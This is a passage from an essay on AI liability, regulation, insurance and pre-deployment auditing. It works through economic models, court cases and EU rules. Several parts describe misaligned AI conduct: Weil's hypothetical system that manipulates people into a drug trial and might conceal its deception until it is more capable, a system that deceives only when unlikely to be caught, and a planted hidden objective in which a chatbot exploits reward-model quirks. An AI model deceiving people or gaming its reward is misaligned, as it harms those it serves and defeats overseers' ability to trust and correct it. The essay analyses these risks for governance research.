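The figure of 7.20 comes from two weaknesses combined. If q is 0.3 but the companies have ample assets, liability costs 3.51. If every victim sues but assets are only 50, it costs 3.45. Either weakness alone makes liability slightly worse than the uniform standard, but together they roughly double its cost, because q multiplies what the company can pay. This suggests worrying most about small companies whose systems could do large and untraceable harm, such as the start-up that scores students.

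When liability is strong, combining it with a regulatory standard works best, but adding the standard improves on liability alone by only about $13,000 per company. An inspection could easily cost more than that. Shavell's result that joint use is better ignores administrative costs, so it does not justify adding a regulator wherever lawsuits are slightly imperfect.

### What opacity does to each quantity

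Opacity lowers q because it makes causes hard to prove and because some victims, such as rejected loan applicants, may never learn that the system was wrong. In the example, when the injurer has ample assets, liability does worse than the uniform standard once q falls below about 0.37.

How far q falls depends partly on what the system records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI system that acts as a doctor. A patient may get worse because the AI made an error, the patient ignored its advice, or the disease took its course. Chan finds that if a court can use the logs, warnings and follow-up instructions to tell these causes apart, strong liability for the AI's errors works as well as accident law can. If the records aren't detailed enough, damages that give the developer a reason to take care also insure patients against their own neglect, and the ideal result may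 be unattainable.

Chan adds that developers can design the records that their liability will depend on, so a developer that expects lawsuits may keep poor ones. A rule about record-keeping before deployment could therefore make later lawsuits work better. Such a rule is much cheaper than a full assessment, and it weakens the claim that opacity is a reason to move away from liability.

Opacity does not change y, but it affects what the developer knows about h. Liability has an advantage in Shavell's model because each company knows how much harm it could do. Suppose instead that the companies in the example know only the average harm. Even with q at 0.8 and ample assets, they all spend ln 8 = 2.08, and the average social cost is 3.33. Liability was clearly better than the uniform standard and is now slightly worse. The regulator has learned nothing and still sets one standard for the average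 harm, under which the average social cost is 3.30.

Regulators sometimes know things that companies do not. Shavell extends the model by adding a component of harm that is common to all companies and visible only to the regulator. The companies expect this component to be $10,000. If it is actually $20,000, the best joint standard rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, the best standard is zero, because the companies are already taking enough care. An authority that collects reports from hundreds of hospitals using the same alert might have this kind of knowledge, but one that sees each new system once, before anybody has used it, probably would not.

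Opacity weakens liability without improving regulation. It could justify a crude regulatory standard where victims rarely win lawsuits, but it does not by itself justify assessment. Shavell's model treats what each side knows as fixed, so it leaves out the value of an assessment, which is the new information it produces.

In this example, an assessment that always revealed h would let the regulator set the right standard for each company. This would cut the average social cost from 3.30 to 2.79, so the assessment would be worth doing at any price below about $510,000 per company. If the assessors classify only 80% of companies correctly, the companies they call dangerous have an expected harm of 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 20 = 148, and those they call safe have an expected harm of 52. With the best standard for each group, the average cost is 3.17. The assessment is then worth only about $130,000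 per company, roughly a quarter of the value of a perfect one, and it would be worth nothing if it were right half the time.

If the companies learned their own h, this information would also lower the cost under strong liability, from 3.33 to 2.82, without any regulatory standard. This is a reason to have someone investigate before deployment, but it does not establish that a regulator should then decide what to release.

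### Uncertainty about the court's standard

Kolstad and colleagues objected that Shavell's case for using liability and regulation together depends on companies being insolvent or escaping suit. They found another reason to combine the two, which is that under negligence a company may not know in advance what standard of care the court will apply. This reason applies even if every victim sues and every company can pay.

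This uncertainty can lead a company to take too much care or too little. Extra care makes an accident less likely, and it also makes the court more likely to excuse the company if one happens. Suppose a company could cause harm of 100 and has the same p(x) as before, so that its ideal care is 2.30. If it thinks the court is equally likely to demand 2.0 or 2.6, spending 2.6 protects it from liability, while spending 2.0 brings expected damages of 0.68, for a total of 2.68. It therefore spends 2.6, which is too much. If the two equally likely standards are instead 0.8 and 3.8, spending 3.8 to avoid liability costs more than spending less and risking damages. Its cheapest choice is 1.61, which is too little. Kolstad and colleagues prove more generally that slight uncertainty leads to too much care and great uncertainty to too little.

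A regulatory standard can correct the second error. Suppose a regulator requires care of at least 1.0 and courts never require less. The company can now rule out the lenient court. It expects to pay for any accident unless it spends 3.8, so its cheapest choice is the ideal level of 2.30, more than twice the regulator's standard. This is why Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a standard used alongside negligence should usually be lower than the care society wants. If a company is already too careful, however, any standard that affects it makes matters worse.

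Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology for which nobody could yet say what courts would consider reasonable. Opaque AI systems are in a similar position, at least until judges have decided more cases. The model therefore supports a modest minimum standard for new kinds of system and less regulation once the case law has settled, but it does not support requiring proof of safety before release.

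A government can also tie regulation and liability together too closely. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel (2023) examined the EU's plans for an AI Act, a directive on AI liability (which the European Commission later withdrew) and a revised directive on defective products. He thought that combining regulation with liability might close gaps left by regulation. But the plans made a defendant's liability depend partly on its regulatory duties, so companies might comply to excess to avoid being sued. He also objected that the EU classified systems by risk without first asking whether the market had failed. A chatbot that invents academic sources is a nuisance, for example, but competition may lead its developer to fix the problem before any law takes effect.

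Other economists have changed the assumptions about who can take care or how fully damages compensate victims. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, stress that people still help operate AI systems, so liability has to give each of them a reason to be careful. Shavell's model has only one injurer. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, consider victims who can limit their own exposure but who die or suffer injuries too serious for money to compensate fully. A negligence rule alone is then inefficient, and adding regulation may help. This result is more relevant to medical software and self-driving cars than to hiring tools.

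### Who will investigate the risk

If assessment is valuable for the information it produces, it matters whether developers would produce that information anyway. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) reviews several models of this question. In Shavell's 1992 model, strict liability gives companies good reason to investigate if they can get a conclusive answer for a fixed price. Friehe and Schulte later found that this no longer holds if the answer may be inconclusive, as tests of an opaque system often are.

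In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, unlike the earlier ones, a company that looks for harm has fewer resources for finishing its product. They mention that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing resources to a team working on long-term risks, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team. In the model, a company that spends a fifth of its resources on investigation has a one-in-five chance of learning how harmful its product is, and a lower chance of having a product to sell. A regulator can investigate only once the product is on the market. It can then fine the company if it has proof of harm, or try to ban the product with or without proof.

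The model's main result is that a company has no reason to investigate harm before launch if the rules lead the regulator to act efficiently afterward. When the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so discovering harm would only expose the company to a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. A company could avoid the ban by revealing the harm, but the fine would then take all its profit. To make companies investigate, the government has to let the regulator act less efficiently, for instance by allowing it to ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small.

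Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that prefer not to know therefore extends to fines as well as lawsuits. The problem is smaller for AI than in the model, which concerns products that a company cannot easily modify. An AI developer that finds a fault can often retrain the system and sell the better version, so it has a reason to look for faults. The model suggests that voluntary investigation will often fall short, but it cannot show whether compulsory assessment would work, because it excludes any investigation by the regulator before launch.

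Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a compulsory test in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can release its system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal any long-run harm but exposes more people to it. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society, and nobody else can observe how optimistic it is.

A developer's optimism about harm weakens liability in the same way as its chance of escaping a lawsuit. A developer that expects every victim to sue but thinks its system is half as harmful as it is will take the same care as one that knows the true harm and expects half of the victims to sue. A government that knew the size of the error could correct for it by doubling the damages. Because the government does not know this, Guerreiro and colleagues find that charges for harm, whether imposed before or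 after the fact, generally do not produce the best outcome. They propose that the regulator cap the number of users in the first stage, then approve or withdraw the system based on the results. This still works if the developer cannot pay for all the harm.

The result depends on a few assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, so the regulator is right by assumption whenever it disagrees with the developer. If the regulator were too pessimistic, the same policy would hold back useful systems. A trial is also worthwhile only if the regulator can still reverse the release. If it cannot, as when a developer has published a system's weights, the best policy in the model is to permit or forbid the release based on present knowledge. In the model, systems whose expected harm is already below their benefit should be released to everyone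 without a trial.

In a version revised in January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues had instead concluded that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that cheap mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The 2026 paper makes approval depend on the test results. Both versions favour mandatory testing, so the case for it is better supported than either view of what should accompany it. According to the 2026 paper, liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides mostly agree about the risk, and courts can measure the harm and trace it to a particular system.

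### Extreme risks and Weil's proposal

The judgment-proof problem is most serious when a system could cause a catastrophe. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and also carry a small risk of harm too large for any company to pay for. They find that courts should set damages for ordinary accidents higher than the actual harm, because this discourages companies from giving the AI too much autonomy. Higher damages can improve welfare even if they reduce spending on research.

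Whether higher damages are enough depends on which risks the safety research reduces. A well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of research that reduces the AI's risks in general, but no liability rule can do so for research that reduces only the extreme risk. Research that prevents crashes of every size pays for itself through lower damages for the small ones, whereas research that prevents only disasters spares the company damages it could never have paid in full. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting the extreme risk can perform better when research reduces only that risk.

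In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil (2024) accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter uninsurable harm. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, and nobody could sue over human extinction. But he doubts that regulators can write good safety rules while alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) is an unsolved technical problem. Applying Shavell's point about knowledge to frontier models, he argues that developers know their systems best, so the law should make them pay for all the harm they cause and let them choose the precautions.

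To deal with insolvency, Weil would have courts award punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to find enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The system has revealed that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more cautious one might have hidden this until it could do much more damage. Weil would therefore make the developer pay damages for the catastrophe it risked as well as for the injuries.

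How well awards for near misses deter developers depends on how common near misses are. Suppose that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm and that a developer and its insurers could pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, awards of $10 billion each add up to $10 trillion. If there are only 10, the awards add up to $100 billion, or 1% of the harm. Weil gives the same two ratios and concedes that the lower one would probably leave developers with too little incentive. Only near misses that lead to a successful suit count, so if opacity prevents half of the victims from winning, the deterrent is half as strong.

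Another difficulty is that the first award could bankrupt the developer, leaving nothing to pay later ones. Suppose there are 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, and a release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The developer should expect about ten near misses, but the first award would take all its assets. It therefore faces a loss of about $10 billion for a release whose expected harm is $100 billion. The proposal works much better if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand, since there would then usually be at most one award to pay. In the more dangerous case, the first award might at least take the system off the market before the catastrophe.

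Near-miss damages also reward developers for preventing near misses, which may not prevent catastrophes. A developer could train away the clumsy deceptions that lead to lawsuits and leave a system that deceives people only when it is unlikely to be caught. Chen and Hua's result about research on extreme risks is consistent with this concern. Weil's proposal needs small and large failures to have common causes, so that fixing one fixes the other. This may be true of many kinds of failure, but nobody has shown it for the kinds that worry him most.

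Compulsory insurance addresses insolvency more directly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024), co-written by Weil, compares it to car insurance, which guarantees victims minimum compensation even if the driver is poor. In the worked example, insurance that raised the companies' effective assets from 50 to 180 would cut the cost of weak liability from 7.20 to 3.51, if each company's premium fully reflected its own risk and care. If insurers could not tell careful companies from careless ones and charged them all the same premium, no company would gain by taking care. The average social cost would then rise to 10, although more victims would receive full compensation.

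Insurance also covers only what the law makes someone pay for, so the scope of liability limits what insurers can regulate, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out. The paper adds that if insurers proved very good at reducing some kind of harm, this would be a reason to make developers more liable for it. Weil himself doubts that liability can deal with harm that is spread across society or has a long chain of causes, such as election interference. He also warns that strict rules might drive developers abroad.

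Weil's scheme needs much of the same knowledge as assessment before deployment. To decide how much insurance a developer must buy, a regulator has to estimate the maximum harm the developer's system is likely to cause. Insurers need similar estimates to set premiums, and a court that punishes a near miss has to judge how large the catastrophe might have been. Weil says this will probably require advances in testing AI models. If warning shots prove rare, he would consider requiring approval before release, as the FDA does for medicines.

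## Court cases and liability rules for opaque systems

In the economic models, q is the chance that a victim sues and wins. People who favour assessment before deployment think opacity makes q small for AI systems. Court cases are one way to check this, because they show what claimants had to prove and what hindered them. Four disputes that each began with a death are worth following closely, two about cars and two about chatbots.

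### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg's death in March 2018 never led to a trial about Uber's conduct. Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms, and a year later an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the backup driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' probation.

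To convict her of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that she departed grossly from the care a reasonable person would take. They had video of her looking down and records of what she was streaming, so they did not need to explain the car's software.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the crash in a November 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed its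 response for another second.

After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board read the labels in the car's logs and found serious faults in the rules that engineers had written for using them. They did not need to know why the software switched between labelling the pedestrian a vehicle and a bicycle. This counts against the claim that opacity makes causes untraceable. But Uber cooperated with the investigation, and federal law bars people from using the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, so a family that refused to settle would have needed its own experts and a court order for the data.

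The Board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. The self-driving division had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The public learned this only because someone had died. Safety self-assessments were voluntary at the time, and the Board recommended that the federal road-safety regulator require one from any company that wants to test self-driving cars on public roads, and review each one.

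### The verdict against Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

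Her family and Angulo sued Tesla for a defective design and failing to warn drivers about Autopilot's limits. They had to prove that these faults contributed to the crash even though McGee had plainly been careless. Tesla stressed that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Electrek (2026), the jury awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

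The jury could reach this verdict without understanding Autopilot's neural networks, because the dispute was about people's decisions. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and the plaintiffs said the company's advertising encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The danger was already known, because in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had urged carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

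Secrecy caused more trouble than the form of the model did. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that Tesla had told the plaintiffs it did not have key data from the crash. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla said it had made a mistake and denied hiding anything. Without the specialist, the jury might never have seen the data.

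The case has also been slow, and more than seven years after the crash, how much Tesla will have to pay is still undecided. The plaintiffs filed their suits in 2021 and 2022, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, and the trial judge upheld the verdict only in February 2026. Tesla has appealed. In July, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relaying an Electrek story, reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. Failing that, they want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut the total to about $172 million.

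### Two suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024, alleging that one of its chatbots had encouraged the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. Her claims included product liability and negligence.

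In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. No jury heard the evidence, because the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, 15 months after Garcia sued. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. Reuters could not obtain the terms (*Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide*, 2026).

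Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had killed himself that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms.

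Nobody can fully explain why a language model produced a particular sentence, but in both cases the families had the text of the conversations. A jury can read what the chatbot wrote and ask whether a careful company would have released a system that writes such things to children. It is harder to decide whether the boy would have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. Examining the model's weights would not help, because the answer depends on the boy's state of mind and the rest of his life. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with some exceptions.

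The Raines' suit brought out a weakness in ChatGPT's safeguards that OpenAI's assessments had not made public. On the day they filed it, OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The safety report it had published with GPT-4o, the model Adam used, discussed the risk that users would come to rely on the model emotionally but did not include this warning, which parents could have used much earlier.

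The same court is now handling 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In December 2026 the parties still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would rule out strict product liability. In 2024 van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung wrote in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that the few courts to consider the question had mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. The ruling in Garcia's case supports the opposite view, but a California court does not have to follow a Florida trial judge.

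KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a newer suit that bears on deterrence. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026, eight months after the Raines sued. His father alleges that ChatGPT had drawn him into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he became suicidal. If this is true, the Raines' widely reported lawsuit was not enough to make OpenAI fix the problem completely. Their suit may still have prevented other deaths, but court records would not show that.

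Governments can also sue, without waiting for an injured person to come forward. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. Suits like these could address harms that are spread across many people and too small for any one victim to take to court.

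### What an expert witness would have to show

The claimants in these cases could point to careless decisions or to a written record of what the system did. Someone injured by a machine that simply behaved strangely may have neither. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) uses three imaginary accidents of this kind to examine what the victim's expert would have to establish.

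In one of them, a street-cleaning robot hits a baby stroller parked in front of an advertising banner with similar colours. The expert needs the robot's logs and technical documents, which often only the manufacturer has. If the stroller is missing from the robot's list of detected objects, the robot probably failed to see it. If the raw sensor data look normal, nobody was jamming the sensors. But the failure could still have several causes:

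- The maker of the vision software may have raised the confidence needed to report an obstacle, because earlier versions saw obstacles everywhere and left streets dirty.
- Someone may have put stickers on the banner that were designed to confuse the software.
- The city may have neglected to install an update that would have fixed the fault.

Each cause points to a different defendant. Perhaps the stroller had no brake on and rolled into the robot's path, in which case the robot may not be at fault. The manufacturer may also be able to show that the same robot stops correctly in almost identical conditions, which would make the accident look like bad luck.

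In another of the accidents, a child runs towards a delivery drone as it lands, and the drone hits him. How well the expert can explain the accident depends heavily on how engineers built the drone. If it has separate components for seeing, planning and steering, the expert can check in turn whether it detected the child, whether the planned path avoided him, and whether the rotors followed that path. With good logs, the expert may be able to reconstruct the whole accident. But if a single network turns camera images directly into rotor speeds, there may be no readable steps in between. The expert can then find correlations but may be unable to identify the cause.

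Uber's car was of the first kind, which helps explain why the Tempe investigators learned so much. Some newer systems are closer to the second, such as Tesla's more advanced driving software, which moved to an end-to-end network in 2024. Future crashes may therefore be harder to investigate than the Tempe case suggests.

The remaining example is a school robot that adapts to the children it works with. In one version, a child grows so attached to it over many months that he withdraws from other people and becomes depressed. An expert would have no moment of failure to reconstruct, and would have to separate the robot's influence from everything else in the child's life. The company could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot learned from this particular child.

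Fernández Llorca and colleagues conclude that the law should lighten the victim's burden of proof. However, they chose their examples to illustrate the difficulties, so these cannot show how common the difficulties are. For instance, they left out accidents that insurance would cover and assumed that the victim sues the companies that supplied the AI components. In practice, the child's parents might find it easier to sue the delivery company. A civil claimant also does not usually have to rule out every other explanation. In the stroller case, normal sensor data and a missing entry in the list of objects might well persuade a judge that a defect was more likely than not.

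### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

American courts have long let people who cannot find out what went wrong inside a machine prove that it was defective without identifying the defect. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer that a product was defective if it failed in a way that sound products ordinarily don't and other causes are unlikely.

Under this doctrine, a plaintiff can win even when no one can explain the failure, as a recent case about an ordinary car shows. In 2017 a modified Ford Mustang exploded, and its owner, Robert Hetsler, was severely burned and lost his hands. Rabb (2026) writes in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that experts never determined the cause, although one theory was that brake fluid had leaked. The trial judge told the jury about the Cassisi inference, Florida's version of the doctrine, and the jury awarded $103 million. An appeals court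 upheld the award in July 2026, but it focused on the weakness of Ford's arguments, so the decision does little to clarify the doctrine's limits.

The doctrine suits the stroller accident well, because a cleaning robot that works properly doesn't drive into strollers. It is much less useful when a system makes mistakes even while working as designed. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert catches 80 of every 100 cases. The 20 patients it misses cannot say that it malfunctioned, since everyone knew it would miss some cases. They would have to argue that the design was defective because a reasonable alternative would have caught more. For that they would need statistics about the alert and its competitors, but not an explanation of why it missed a particular patient.

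Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey make an argument similar to Ramakrishnan's in *Untangling AI Liability* (abstract on LexBlog). They argue that courts can often use tests like this to judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the system reached its decision. They think choosing among liability rules will be harder, because no single rule will suit every use of AI. The Tesla verdict supports them so far, and the dispute about whether ChatGPT is a product illustrates the difficulty they expect.

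### The European rules on proof

The European Union has gone further by legislating rules for complex products. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Courts may take years to decide enough cases for anyone to judge how well it works.

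Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the defendant to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This right to disclosure is new in many European countries, where claimants have had far weaker rights to an opponent's documents than in the United States.

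Under Article 10, the claimant bears the burden of proof, but courts must presume a defect if the defendant has not disclosed required evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If a product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, courts must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

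Another presumption in Article 10 deals with opacity directly. The court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving it because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and states that a claimant does not have to explain how an AI system works to establish this difficulty. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

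These rules would help the family in the stroller accident at almost every step. If the manufacturer withheld the logs, the court would presume a defect. If it handed over logs that nobody could interpret, the family could rely on the obvious malfunction or on the difficulty of proof. Under such a rule, Tesla's failure to produce its crash data could also have led the court to presume a defect.

However, a developer cannot disclose records that it never made, so Article 9 does little to stop companies from choosing not to investigate. The presumptions also help only claimants who can show that their version of events is likely. Suppose that a timely alert would have saved the leg in 40% of cases like the sepsis patient's. The failure to warn then probably did not cause the loss of the leg, so the presumptions would not help this patient. The patient would face the same difficulty if the software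 were perfectly transparent, because it comes from the uncertain course of the disease.

The presumption about safety rules links liability to regulation. If a regulator requires certain tests before release and the developer skips them, an injured person may be able to use the breach to establish a defect. Detailed rules before deployment can therefore make lawsuits easier to win, an advantage that direct comparisons of the two approaches tend to leave out. Sarel's worry that companies would comply excessively also applies here.

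The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss. Article 10 therefore does not help a rejected job applicant or a borrower with an unfair credit score, even though opacity may be a bigger obstacle for them than for someone injured by a robot.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped some of these people. It covered claims under national fault-based law, including some discrimination claims, and would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If the claimant proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw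 the proposal, saying it foresaw no agreement. The European Parliament later declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press. The withdrawal leaves a gap for decision-making systems, which cause many of the harms that first drew lawyers' attention to opacity.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

If the law made claims much easier to win, companies would buy insurance against them, and the effect on safety would depend partly on what insurers required of their customers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, expect insurers to require little that matters, based on evidence from cybersecurity.

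In 2002 California became the first American state to make companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance to cover the cost. By 2015 the average legal bill for a breach was $1.07 million, more than companies spent on detecting and investigating it. Many officials hoped that insurers would study their claims, find out which precautions worked and charge careful companies less, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

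Schwarcz and Wolff say that this mostly did not happen. Insurers had poor data because most kinds of attack went unreported and attackers kept changing their methods. Checking a large company's network thoroughly takes expertise and money, so insurers sent out questionnaires instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second check on a user's identity, such as a code sent to a phone) while leaving some old accounts without it. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to improve their security. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

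Liability sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers supplied by insurers after an attack may not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because a claimant could use the record in court. Ramakrishnan fears the same incentive among AI developers, and in this industry its effects were visible.

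They think most of these problems will be at least as bad for AI. For example, a company that suffers a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, so the incident will not appear in anyone's data about AI. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are public and frequent enough for insurers to build good models. They therefore favour rules that make companies test their systems and report incidents. But they admit that regulators will have trouble choosing safeguards, for many of the same reasons that insurers do.

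Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of using an annual questionnaire, and they agree on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication. Trout works for a start-up that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the answer, although he says he finished the research before he joined. *Operational Agency* (2026) also expects AI insurers to tie premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurers came to do, but acknowledges that cyber insurers have struggled to work out which controls reduce risk the most.

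Trout's more original point is that even a crude premium, which ignores a developer's precautions, discourages excessive deployment. The insurer still charges more as the developer deploys its systems more widely. The worked example in the previous section left out this effect because the companies in it could choose how careful to be but not how much to do. The effect is a real benefit, but such a premium discourages careful and careless deployment equally.

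For catastrophic risks, Trout points to nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000 years. He proposes that AI companies form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would inspect its members and pay for shared safety research. Liability alone gives companies too little reason to pay for such research, because their competitors also benefit from it. A writer for the Institute for Law & AI concedes this, despite wanting liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance. But nuclear insurers worked alongside a regulator with the power to license reactors, so their record does not show what insurance would achieve by itself.

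Sharkey and Abraham are optimistic for a different reason. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they predict that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. The US cyber insurance market is now worth $16.5 billion a year. Similar growth in AI insurance would let victims collect damages more often. But it would not answer Schwarcz and Wolff, who accept that the cyber insurance market grew but argue that it did little for security.

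So far, many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI-related damage. By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Small companies without cover are likely to be unable to pay damages if they lose in court.

Comparing attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones would help settle the dispute about cybersecurity, but neither Schwarcz and Wolff's articles nor Trout's reply does this. Both sides support laws that require AI companies to disclose their safeguards, because insurers cannot price hidden risks, and both praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 for this reason. The act does little to strengthen the threat of damages, and it caps its penalties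 at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

### What so few cases can reveal

None of the claimants in the four disputes lost because they could not explain a neural network. This is weak evidence that opacity rarely matters, because people with hopeless cases seldom find a lawyer. The four deaths were also unusually easy to connect to an AI system. The families knew which product was involved and had a crash or a written conversation to show a court, whereas a rejected job applicant may have neither advantage.

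A settlement can compensate a family and scare a company into changing its product, but it sets no precedent and often keeps the evidence private. The parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and final judgments can take years or even decades, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. The Tesla case reached a verdict partly because Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. Many similar cases against the company had ended in dismissal or settlement (Fortune, 2025). Character.AI and Google, by contrast, settled while social media companies facing comparable claims prepared for trial (Miller, 2026, *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*).

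Suppose that a faulty system harms 1,000 people. Fifty of them find out what happened and ten sue. Nine settle, and the other wins at trial. Only 1% of the victims received anything, but someone who looked only at verdicts would conclude that victims always win. To estimate q, researchers would need to find out how many of the people a system harmed were compensated, and lawsuits don't identify everyone who was harmed.

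## Experiments on whether assessors can find hidden faults

Researchers measure how well assessors find faults in opaque systems by planting a fault in a model and asking people who do not know what the fault is to look for it. After a real assessment, nobody knows how many faults the assessors missed, but in these experiments the researchers can count them. Nearly all of this work uses language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

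### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known experiment is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted a fault that could plausibly arise from the way companies train chatbots. A company usually builds a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate an answer, and then trains the chatbot to get high scores from it. If the reward model has quirks, the chatbot may learn to exploit them instead of learning to be helpful.

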